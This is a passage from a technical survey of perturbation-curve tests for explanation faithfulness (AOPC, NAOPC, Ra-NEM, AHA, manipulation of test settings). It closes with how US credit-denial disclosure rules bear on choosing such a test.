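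| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Anchors looks for a few words that nearly always preserve the prediction. It has better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary models but worse sufficiency on the models retrained on incomplete text, and neither pair of confidence intervals overlaps. So this retraining can reverse a method ranking. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets.

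Hase and colleagues attribute the worse scores on retrained models to the loss of an artefact. They argue that when incomplete texts are unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find words whose removal sends its confidence to 0 or 1. Retraining may also have changed which words the model uses on intact text, as training on incomplete pictures can change what image networks use. The incomplete texts used in retraining also match the sufficiency test better than the comprehensiveness test, which keeps 50% to 95% of the words.

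### Fine-tuning with every amount of masking

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tune RoBERTa with half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random. They then grade heatmaps for this same model, without using a substitute model.

They ran three checks on 16 datasets. In the first, masked fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on intact text. The second check masked every token, leaving only the length of the text. A sensible model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning fell below this baseline, while models with masked fine-tuning reached it.

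For the third check, Madsen and colleagues masked the words that each heatmap ranked highest and compared the model's internal activations with those for randomly masked validation texts. The comparison matters because masking by heatmap is selective, whereas the masking in training was random. After masked fine-tuning, a statistical test found no consistent difference, apart from a few datasets at 100% masking, exceptions that they attribute to the test. They acknowledge that the test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can never prove that inputs are familiar.

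One way to grade a method is to mask the top-ranked tenth of the tokens, compute a new heatmap for the masked text, mask another tenth, and so on. Recomputing helps with duplicates, because a second copy of a clue may become important only after the first is masked. But the resulting curve measures a series of heatmaps, and a user normally gets only the one for the intact text.

The score is the area between a method's curve and the curve for random masking. On SST-2, the dataset of film-review sentences, it came out as follows, in percent:

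| Method | Signed values | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |

Whether gradient times input beats a random order depends on how negative values are treated, a choice that also changed its score in the image study by Blücher and colleagues. Leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to tokens, scores best in both columns. Madsen and colleagues expected this because methods that use masking benefit from a model trained to handle it, but part of the lead may arise because the method and the test both mask tokens.

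Their gradient heatmaps had a relative score of 40.4% on SST-2, compared with 26.1% in an earlier test that retrained RoBERTa after each removal. They say their approach "drastically outperforms" the earlier one but concede that the comparison is imperfect because the models differ.

### Why raw AOPC values differ between models

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that models can differ in AOPC even when every heatmap is perfect. They define comprehensiveness as the AOPC with the most relevant words first and sufficiency as the AOPC with the least relevant words first, averaged over all $N$ removals. For four small models with four inputs each, they worked out the lowest and highest values that any order of removal can reach:

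| How the model forms its score of 1.0 | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 if input 1 *or* 2 is present, 0.3 if 3 *or* 4 is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 if inputs 1 *and* 2 are present, 0.3 if 3 *and* 4 are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The top row uses the same contributions as regions A to D in the earlier toy case. Its best AOPC is 0.75 instead of 0.60 because Edin and colleagues leave the intact input out of the average. The model in the second row has a higher maximum because it depends mostly on one input, so deleting the input that a correct heatmap ranks first removes most of the score.

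The last two rows show the effect of interactions. The score drops only when both inputs of a pair are removed in the "or" model, but removing either one is enough to lower it in the "and" model. As a result, the worst possible heatmap for the "and" model has a higher comprehensiveness (0.65) than a perfect heatmap for the "or" model (0.60).

The correction rescales each value by the limits for that model and that text:

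$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

(The equation in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would make every result zero or negative, but the paper's algorithm uses the version above.) An AOPC of 0.675 becomes 0.70 for the top model in the table and 0.59 for the one below it.

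Finding the exact limits requires comparing every order in which words can be removed, and a 12-word text has 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use *beam search*, which builds orders word by word and keeps only the few most promising at each step. This took about ten minutes for a 512-token text.

One study tested eight explanation methods on twelve models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and around 0.8 for a BERT model. An AOPC of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

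To see what the correction changed, they computed Kendall's $\tau$ between the rankings before and after it, where 1 means no change:

| Dataset | Models, compr. | Methods, compr. | Models, suff. | Methods, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

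The correction changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods in every case except sufficiency on SNLI. It can change the ranking of methods only because the limits vary from text to text, which gives some texts more weight in the average. Edin and colleagues conclude that researchers can skip the correction when they compare methods on a single model. They also list eleven studies that compared raw values across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. This criticism does not apply to the reversal between LIME and Anchors, which concerns the order of methods within each kind of model.

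Even after the correction, DecompX, the best method on the longer Yelp reviews, had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model. Its heatmaps may still describe both models equally truthfully. The search for the highest AOPC tries many masked versions of a text, so it can find an order of masking words that makes the score fall faster only because the model responds oddly to mask tokens. A method can get a low value just because such an order exists.

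### Keeping the number of words equal

Masked fine-tuning relies on a mask token from the first phase of training, so it cannot be applied directly to decoder-only models such as Llama, which generate text one token at a time. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test by Zhao and Shan that randomly removes words from the input to such models, guided by the heatmap.

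The test rescales the heatmap values to lie between 0 and 1. For sufficiency, it keeps word $i$ with a probability equal to its value $s_i$ and otherwise replaces the word's internal representation with zeros. For comprehensiveness, it keeps the word with probability $1-s_i$. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's predictions for the next token before and after the change, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every word is zero. The scores are

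$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0},$$

and higher counts as better for both.

Unlike a perturbation curve, this test uses the size of the heatmap values. In the sufficiency test, the expected number of words kept is the sum of the $s_i$, so a method with generally high values keeps more of the text and gets a better score. On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random values kept 80 words on average, while a method called Value Zeroing kept 8.

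Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every value in a heatmap to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. A heatmap with the values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 ranks the words in the same order as one with their squares, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09, but the first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second keeps 1.26. For a target of $\pi = 0.42$, the exponent is 2 for the first heatmap and 1 for the second, which makes them identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

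These are the sufficiency results for six of the methods on IMDb with Llama. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients and attention.

| Method | Words kept, original test | Original score | Score with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
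| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random values drop from second place to last, attention rises from near the bottom to first, and Grad-ELLM slips to third. Grad-ELLM stays first on comprehensiveness, but by a much smaller relative margin. In the original test it scored 0.013 and the next best method scored 0.006. With equal numbers of words, it scores 0.437 and attention scores 0.433.

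Huang and Chan conclude that no method dominates on sufficiency and that Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness on both Llama and Mistral-7B. The Llama average depends heavily on one of the five datasets, BoolQ, where scores are several times higher than elsewhere. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM ranks fourth of nine methods on Llama. For each model and dataset, Huang and Chan used these same scores to choose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses, but they ran most of the other methods with default settings.

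The outcome also depends on whether the model can shift its attention to the remaining words. In a second version of the test, Huang and Chan prevented this by holding the attention weights at their values for the intact text. Grad-ELLM then came seventh on average comprehensiveness for Llama but stayed first for Mistral.

Deleting the same number of words for each method does not make the altered text familiar to the model, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. On SST-2 with Mistral, random values had the best comprehensiveness score of the nine methods, at 0.466, compared with 0.435 for integrated gradients and 0.431 for Grad-ELLM. Random values contain no information about the model, so a high comprehensiveness score on that dataset cannot be evidence that a heatmap is faithful.

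## Training and tuning explanations to score well on the curve

Most explanation methods start from an idea of what importance means, such as the slope of the score or a fair division of it, and researchers test the result with a perturbation curve afterwards. Some researchers now search directly for the heatmap that gives the best area under the curve. A method built this way will probably win a comparison that uses the same curve, so its win has to be interpreted differently than it would be for other methods.

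### Searching for the best order

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used beam search to find the order of words with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a RoBERTa model that classifies film-review sentences. The search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.218 for the gradient and 0.006 for a random order. With 100 candidates at each step, the search took slightly less time than LIME. With a single candidate, it took a tenth of the time and still scored 0.697. Edin and colleagues later used beam search to estimate the highest possible AOPC.

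Zhou and Shah call a measure *solvable* if one can search for the explanation that scores best on it. The curve-based scores are solvable because computing them takes only the input, the heatmap and the model, and whoever makes the heatmap has all three. Zhou and Shah ask why anyone would use LIME instead of searching for the best-scoring explanation directly, if the score represents the quality of an explanation.

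### How Ra-NEM learns a ranking

Trying out every pixel at every step would take far too long for a photograph with 50,176 of them. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel instead train a network to predict a good ranking. Their method, Ra-NEM, relies on the fact that the insertion score is an average. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ top-ranked pixels, and $\delta(x, T_k)$ the evaluated model's probability for its original class when only those pixels come from the photograph. Then

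$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\delta(x,T_k) = \mathbb{E}_k\left[\delta(x,T_k)\right],$$

where the expectation is over a $k$ drawn at random from 1 to $d$, with all values equally likely. Raising the score for random values of $k$ therefore raises the area under the whole curve. Each training step works as follows:

1. The evaluated model, whose weights stay fixed, processes a photograph. A second network, the masking network, reads the model's internal signals and gives every pixel a value.
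2. The program adds random noise to the values, sorts the pixels and keeps the top $k$.
3. It fills the other pixels with zeros, a blurred copy of the photograph or noise, choosing the filling at random.
4. The evaluated model processes the result, and the program adjusts the masking network to raise the probability of the original class.

The difficulty is in the second step. A pixel is either kept or replaced, so a tiny change in its value usually has no effect, and the program cannot tell in which direction to adjust it. Ra-NEM uses the strict mask to produce the image, but calculates the adjustments as if the mask were the smooth function

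$$m_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-a_{(k)})}},$$

where $a_i$ is the pixel's value including the noise and $a_{(k)}$ is the value at the cut-off. The slope of this function is 0.25 at the cut-off and about 0.02 four units away from it, so training mainly adjusts pixels that are close to being kept or dropped. The noise gives lower-ranked pixels an occasional chance to be kept.

Møller and colleagues trained on 10,000 photographs without using their labels, drawing six values of $k$ at a time for each photograph, which gives only a rough estimate of the area. By the error bound in their paper, an estimate for one photograph would need about 184 random values to fall within 0.1 of the true area 95% of the time. But the errors partly cancel over thousands of photographs, and using more than six values brought only small gains. On a ResNet50, the final score was 0.520 with one value, 0.607 with six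 and 0.617 with eight. Training took about 12 minutes, after which Ra-NEM produced heatmaps roughly 3,000 times as fast as RISE.

### Which removal order the training covers

The paper states that the insertion and deletion areas add up to 1 if both use the same filling. This holds only for one removal order. In the paper's equation for the deletion curve, the image after $i$ removals keeps the top $d-i$ pixels, so the removed pixels are the $i$ lowest-ranked ones. The equation therefore describes least-relevant-first removal, which uses the same images as insertion. (The sum is exactly 1 apart from a negligible term for the ends of the curve.)

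The accompanying text describes removal "in the order of decreasing relevance", which would mean most relevant first. The identity doesn't apply to that order, because removal then produces images that keep the lowest-ranked pixels, which insertion never does.

Ra-NEM's training also uses only images that keep the top-ranked pixels. The paper reports the insertion area minus the deletion area and cites as its standard the test by Petsiuk and colleagues, which deletes the most relevant pixels first. If the evaluation follows that test, the deletion half of the score measures something Ra-NEM was not directly trained for. This makes no difference for an additive model, but when parts of the image interact, the best pixel order for insertion can differ from the best order for deletion.

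### When the best pair leaves out the best single part

Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the best area also picks out the best set of pixels at every size if the best sets are nested, meaning that the best $k$ pixels to keep are always among the best $k+1$. Additive models meet this condition because the best $k$ parts are those with the $k$ largest contributions.

A model with three parts can break the corresponding condition for removal. Suppose its score is 1.0 and drops as follows:

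| Parts removed | Drop in score |
|---|---|
| a | 0.3 |
| b or c | 0.1 |
| a and either b or c | 0.4 |
| b and c | 0.9 |
| all three | 1.0 |

Here b and c can largely replace each other, so the score falls sharply only when both are removed. Removing a does the most damage of any single removal, but the most damaging pair to remove is b and c. No ranking can put a first and also have b and c in the first two places.

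After one removal, the order a, b, c has an AOPC of 0.15, and the order b, c, a has 0.05. After three removals, a, b, c has 0.425 and b, c, a has 0.50. Which heatmap scores better therefore depends on when the experimenter stops, even though the model has not changed. A single ranking cannot show both that part a matters most on its own and that b and c matter most together.

The same model does meet the condition for keeping parts. Keeping only b gives a score of 0.6, and keeping only a gives 0.1. The best pair to keep is a and b, which scores 0.9. Part c could replace b in both cases. So the order b, a, c is best at every size for insertion, and Ra-NEM's training would reward this order. The table compares it with the two orders above, using the same filling for insertion and deletion and averaging the scores after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps.

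| Order | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.500 | 0.575 | −0.075 |
| b, a, c | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0.575 | 0.500 | 0.075 |

The best order for insertion is the worst for deletion, and the order b, c, a scores best on the difference between the two. Even a perfectly trained Ra-NEM could therefore score below another method on the measure that the paper reports.

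Møller and colleagues concede that nested sets are unrealistic for many real models, but reply, fairly, that Ra-NEM can still learn a useful compromise across sizes. They go too far when they argue that any method that produces a single heatmap implicitly assumes nesting of the best sets. Every ranking produces nested sets, but a person can publish a ranking without claiming that each set is the best of its size.

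### Results on four image models

The main comparison covered nine explanation methods and 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the masking networks had not seen in training. Insertion started from a blurred copy, and deletion filled with zeros. These are the values of insertion minus deletion for three of the methods:

| Evaluated model | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
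| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |
| Average | 0.494 | 0.422 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM came first on three of the four models, but some of its leads are less secure than the average scores suggest. Møller and colleagues report that most differences were significant at the 0.001 level, but the exceptions include those between Ra-NEM and the runners-up on two models, RISE on the ResNet50 and integrated gradients on the ViT. When they trained Ra-NEM five more times for the ResNet50, it scored between 0.581 and 0.602, beating RISE every time but never reaching the 0.607 from the main comparison.

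Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE according to the paper's text and 0.137 behind according to the detailed results. RISE found better rankings by the same measure, which is clear evidence that Ra-NEM failed to optimise it. Møller and colleagues suspect that the masking network sometimes predicts the wrong area because it does not test its prediction on the photograph. In two of their VGG16 examples, it confused the foreground with the background.

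They also repeated the test on ConvNeXt with noise, zeros or a blur as the filling. Ra-NEM came first each time, followed by RISE and integrated gradients, so they call the ranking stable. But they compared only three methods on one model, and they had trained Ra-NEM with all three fillings. Its lead over RISE also shrank from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with the blur. In the main comparison, which uses a blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, integrated gradients beats RISE on the same model.

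Another experiment suggests that Ra-NEM doesn't win only because it was trained with the fillings used in the test. A version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt, compared with 0.468 for the version trained with all three fillings, so what it learned evidently carried over to fillings that weren't in its training.

### Checks that use something other than the area

Møller and colleagues ran three more tests. One measures how much of the image an experimenter has to replace before the predicted class changes. On the ResNet50, this took 16.8% of the image with Ra-NEM, 24.2% with RISE and 31.3% with integrated gradients. Ra-NEM's lead was larger on ConvNeXt. But this test is closely related to the deletion curve, because it also replaces parts of the image with zeros and measures the same model's response.

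Another test adds slight noise to the photograph and measures how much the heatmap changes. Ra-NEM's heatmaps changed least, with an average score of 0.152, compared with 0.362 for RISE. Stability is useful, but a method that produced the same heatmap for every photograph would get a perfect score.

The remaining test replaces the evaluated model's weights with random ones, which should change any heatmap that describes the model. The average rank correlation between Ra-NEM's heatmaps before and after the replacement was only 0.051. Møller and colleagues conclude that Ra-NEM depends on how the model works and has not simply learned to outline objects.

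That conclusion is too strong. The masking network gets all its information from the evaluated model's internal signals, so randomizing that model's weights leaves the network without usable input. A network that had learned only to outline objects from those signals would fail in the same way, and so would pass the test. Møller and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising because of this design.

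### A ranking trained on both curves

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues train their explanation method, AHA, to minimise the deletion score minus the insertion score. AHA's training therefore includes removing the most relevant parts of the input first, which Ra-NEM's training does not.

It also smooths the sorting in a different way. The program gives each region a share of every place in the ranking, rather than a single place, and the share is larger when the region's value is closer to the target for that place. For example, if two regions have values of 0.9 and 0.6, and the targets are 1.0 for first place and 0.5 for second, a mild setting gives the first region 54% of first place and the second region 46%. A sharper setting gives them 95% and 5%. Because the shares change gradually with the values, the program can calculate how to improve the values.

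During training, AHA ranks the squares of a grid with 7 to 28 squares on each side. It does this partly for speed and partly because, according to Schinagl and colleagues, an optimiser that ranked single pixels could exploit fine patterns that happen to disrupt the evaluated model. The resulting heatmap would score well by exploiting the model's weaknesses. Ra-NEM ranks single pixels, so it lacks this protection.

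The table shows the insertion score minus the deletion score for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. TIS removes sets of image patches and measures the effect. MDA, like AHA, directly optimises the test score, but it does so by optimising the order of patches separately for each photograph.

| Method | Main test | MDA's test |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.496 | 0.565 |
| MDA | 0.456 | 0.624 |
| AHA | 0.473 | 0.716 |
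| AHA with three extra steps | 0.527 | 0.756 |

The main test covers 50,000 photographs and averages over three fillings. The MDA study's test uses 5,000 photographs that the model classifies with high confidence, filling with black for deletion and with a blur adjusted to each photograph for insertion. MDA scores worse than TIS on the main test but better on the MDA study's test. AHA scores better than TIS on the main test only after three extra training steps on the same photograph being scored.

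AHA's explainer takes the photograph and the class as input, but not the evaluated model's internal signals. In one additional experiment, an AHA explainer trained for a different transformer, ViT-B/32, scored 0.650 on ViT-B/16, while MDA scored 0.624 after optimising for ViT-B/16 itself. A heatmap can therefore score higher without any information specific to the evaluated model. Schinagl and colleagues point out that accurate models tend to use similar evidence, so the transferred heatmaps may still be largely right. When the explainer was trained for ViT-B/16 and tested on ViT-B/32, it scored 0.683, below MDA's 0.708.

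AHA also came first on ROAD, with 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS, though ROAD is another removal test. On a benchmark of object outlines, AHA scored slightly below MDA and above TIS. Schinagl and colleagues take this as a sign that AHA's results are not an artefact of its training goal, but agreement with outlines measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

They also created a case with a known answer by adding a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and training ViT-B/16 for one more round. The model then correctly classified all the sunglasses photographs with a circle. The AHA explainer, which had been trained with the original model, at first highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. Within five extra steps with the altered model, its heatmap shifted to the circle. The paper gives examples of this shift but no success rate. The examples suggest that optimising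 the curve can uncover a real shortcut, and that a learned explainer can miss it if the model has changed since the explainer was trained.

### Changing the test to suit the method

Researchers can also leave the heatmaps as they are and search for a test that favours them. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, measured how much this can achieve. They varied three settings, using only values that are common in published studies:

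- the number of pixels replaced at each step (three values);
- the filling (normally distributed noise, uniform noise or a blur);
- whether to normalise the heatmap's values first.

This gives 18 combinations. For each of three explanation methods, they looked for the combination that made it look best relative to the other two. These are the deletion scores on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, where lower is better:

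| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual choice | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method can come first, although the gradient and KernelSHAP differ by only about 0.4 in the last two rows, which could be chance. LRP's drop from first place to a clear last is more convincing. On MNIST, changing the filling from uniform noise to a blur was enough to move LRP from last place to first and the gradient from first to second. Manipulation did not always work, as the gradient stayed first in every reported comparison on ImageNet and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

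Wickstrøm and colleagues also improved the score of one method at a time, regardless of the others. LRP's score on ImageNet fell from 129.61 to 41.48. This drop exaggerates the improvement, because the scores appear to be sums over steps. If so, doubling the number of pixels per step would by itself lower the score to about 65, because it halves the number of steps.

A researcher who reports only one setting can often find one that favours their method, even if the method is no better than the others. Suppose three methods are equally good and chance decides the winner in each of nine independent settings. The probability that a given method wins at least once is $1-(2/3)^9$, or about 97%. Real settings are related, so the true figure would be lower.

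As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods in every setting and average the ranks. On their scale, where 0 is best, LRP scored 0.29 over all four datasets, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. The gradient had come first on three of the four datasets with the usual settings, so averaging changes the ranking considerably. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is much smaller than the variation between settings.

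Averaging makes it harder to benefit from one lucky setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to include. If method A wins in six of nine settings, adding four variants of a setting that favours method B gives B seven wins out of 13. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen settings can make manipulation easier, and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared. Averaging also doesn't help if a method was trained on all the settings. On ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM would have the best average rank over noise, zeros and blur, the three fillings used in its training.

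### A definition or a test

Someone who defines faithfulness as a good area under the curve has good reason to optimise it. Møller and colleagues argue from this definition, and their title addresses readers who accept it. For those readers, Ra-NEM's higher average is a real improvement. It means that keeping the pixels Ra-NEM ranks highest preserves these models' scores better than keeping those that most other methods select.

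Researchers can define a good explanation as one that scores well on the perturbation curve, but they cannot then use the same curve as evidence that the definition is right. Zhou and Shah explain this with what they call the duality of definition and evaluation, which means that any explanation method can serve as a measure that ranks it first. For example, if heatmaps were graded by how close they are to the gradient, the gradient would always win. The perturbation curve is a better measure because it records how the model responds to changes, but a method that optimises it wins for the same reason.

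If LIME does better on a curve than another method, and neither was designed using that curve, the result is some evidence in LIME's favor because it could easily have been different. A high score for Ra-NEM or AHA mostly shows that the training worked. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) adds that a score can lose validity once people develop methods for it. Even if high scores went with good explanations among older methods, the link may not hold for new methods built to score highly.

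Changing the evaluated model can also raise the scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly improved the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores of text classifiers' explanations without changing the classifiers' predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. This was possible because a model can treat texts with missing words differently from ordinary ones.

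Independent evidence has to come from information that the optimiser did not have. Zhou and Shah got some by giving sentences random labels and then planting text that matched the new label, so that a model could succeed only by using the planted text. They measured what share of the planted words each method ranked at the top. When they planted single words, their search, LIME and leave-one-out all found every one. When they planted whole sentences in only one of the two classes, their search did best, at 92%.

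With sentences planted in both classes, the search found 67%, LIME 72% and the gradient 70%. The gradient had scored only 0.218 on the curve for film reviews, against 0.720 for the search, yet it was slightly better at finding this known cause. Zhou and Shah attribute this to the fact that deleting a planted sentence does not turn the text into an example of the other class, which would need its own planted sentence. The search can only find words whose removal or presence changes the score, so it misses part of what the model uses when other words keep the score from changing.

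## Choosing a test for credit-denial explanations

Whether a perturbation curve is a suitable test depends partly on what people need the explanation for. That need is hard to determine from image and text benchmarks, but it is clearer for credit denials because United States law requires lenders to explain a denial and sets rules for what the explanation must contain.

### What lenders have to disclose

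Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*). An applicant who asks within 60 days must receive the reasons within 30 days. The lender must give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

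The interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and that a lender may not leave out a principal reason. The reasons must therefore be faithful to the decision. But a lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help.

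The CFPB told lenders, in a circular on artificial intelligence and complex credit models, not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons were inaccurate. It withdrew its circulars on this subject in 2025, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the regulation and the interpretation still apply.

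None of these texts prescribes a test for accuracy. A lender that wants to check its reasons has to choose one.

### Three choices in a faithfulness test

Shanklin and colleagues describe any test of a fixed model by three choices:

- the *comparisons*, meaning which altered inputs the experimenter compares with the original and how much weight each one gets;
- the *assessment*, meaning which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour;
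- the *aggregation*, meaning how to combine the assessments into one number.

In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation $e$ for input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\left[\ell(\omega;s)\right],$$

where $s$ is the model's score, $\nu$ the distribution of comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ the assessment and $\mathcal{A}$ the aggregation.

AOPC fits this form. Each comparison draws a number $k$ from 0 to $L$, with all values equally likely, and replaces the $k$ top-ranked regions of $x$ with random colours to get $x'$. The assessment is the drop $s(x)-s(x')$, and the aggregation is the mean.

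Each choice could have been different. With regions ranked A, B, C, D, AOPC uses the image without A and the image without both A and B, but never the image without B alone. If replacing a region raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8, AOPC counts that as −0.2, whereas a measure called PGI takes the absolute change and counts it as 0.2. Because AOPC uses the mean, a large drop at one step can make up for small drops at others.

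Here are six of the tests in this form:

| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC | Top $k$ regions replaced, for each $k$ | Score falls | Mean |
| Insertion score | Top $k$ pixels restored to a blurred image, for each $k$ | Score is high | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | Marked words deleted | Score falls | None, one comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only marked words kept | Score stays high | None, one comparison |
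| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Heatmap values predict the change in score | Mean squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of equal size replaced | Summed heatmap values follow the drop in score | Correlation |

Only infidelity and faithfulness correlation use the size of the heatmap values. The scheme leaves out ROAR because its retraining changes the model as well as the input.

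### Four tests, four rankings

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests *rank-non-equivalent* if, for at least one model and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders, so a single example is enough to prove it.

Their example is a model with four features, each either present or absent. Its score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 1 when all four are present. Removing only feature 1 lowers the score by 0.60, removing only feature 2 lowers it by 0.15, only feature 3 by 0.10, and only feature 4 by 0.05. When only two features are present, the score is 0.35 for features 2 and 3, 0.30 for 3 and 4, 0.25 for 1 and 4, and 0.05 for 1 and 2. When only one feature is present, the score is 0.

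Suppose one explanation marks features 2 and 3, and another marks 3 and 4. Keeping only the marked features leaves a score of 0.35 for the first explanation and 0.30 for the second, so the first has better sufficiency. Deleting the marked features leaves 0.25 for the first and 0.05 for the second, so the second has better comprehensiveness.

The table shows the heatmaps behind these two explanations and a third heatmap from the same example. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the top two features of each heatmap. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, and AOPC covers all four removals.

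| Heatmap values for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | AOPC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

All four tests rank the heatmaps differently. The heatmap in the top row gives the exact drop for each individual feature, but it comes last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which here test only pairs of features. It comes first on AOPC because that score includes the removal of feature 1 alone.

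The example has no sampling noise and no unfamiliar inputs, since the model is defined for every combination of features. But it was built to make these tests disagree, and it does not show how often they disagree on real models.

### How the bank's procedure selects reasons

Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied to patent it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) starts with a model that predicts the probability of default. It compares the declined applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and divides the difference between the two scores among the applicant's characteristics.

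They measure the difference in *log-odds*, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a default probability $p$. If $f$ is the log-odds, $D$ marks the declined applicant's values and $A$ the approved profile's, the contribution of the first of two factors is

$$E_1=\tfrac12\Big\{\big[f(x_1^D,x_2^D)-f(x_1^A,x_2^D)\big]+\big[f(x_1^D,x_2^A)-f(x_1^A,x_2^A)\big]\Big\}.$$

The formula averages the effect of switching factor 1 when factor 2 has the declined applicant's value and the effect when factor 2 has the approved value. With more factors, the method averages over all the orders in which they could switch. This is *Baseline Shapley*, or B-Shap, a version of the Shapley value that uses one fixed reference. The factors with the largest contributions become the reasons in the notice.

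In a simulated example, a lender refuses anyone whose predicted default probability is above 25%, and one applicant's is 29.4%. After Nair and colleagues group closely related variables, credit age accounts for 59% of the difference from the reference and recent credit inquiries for 36%.

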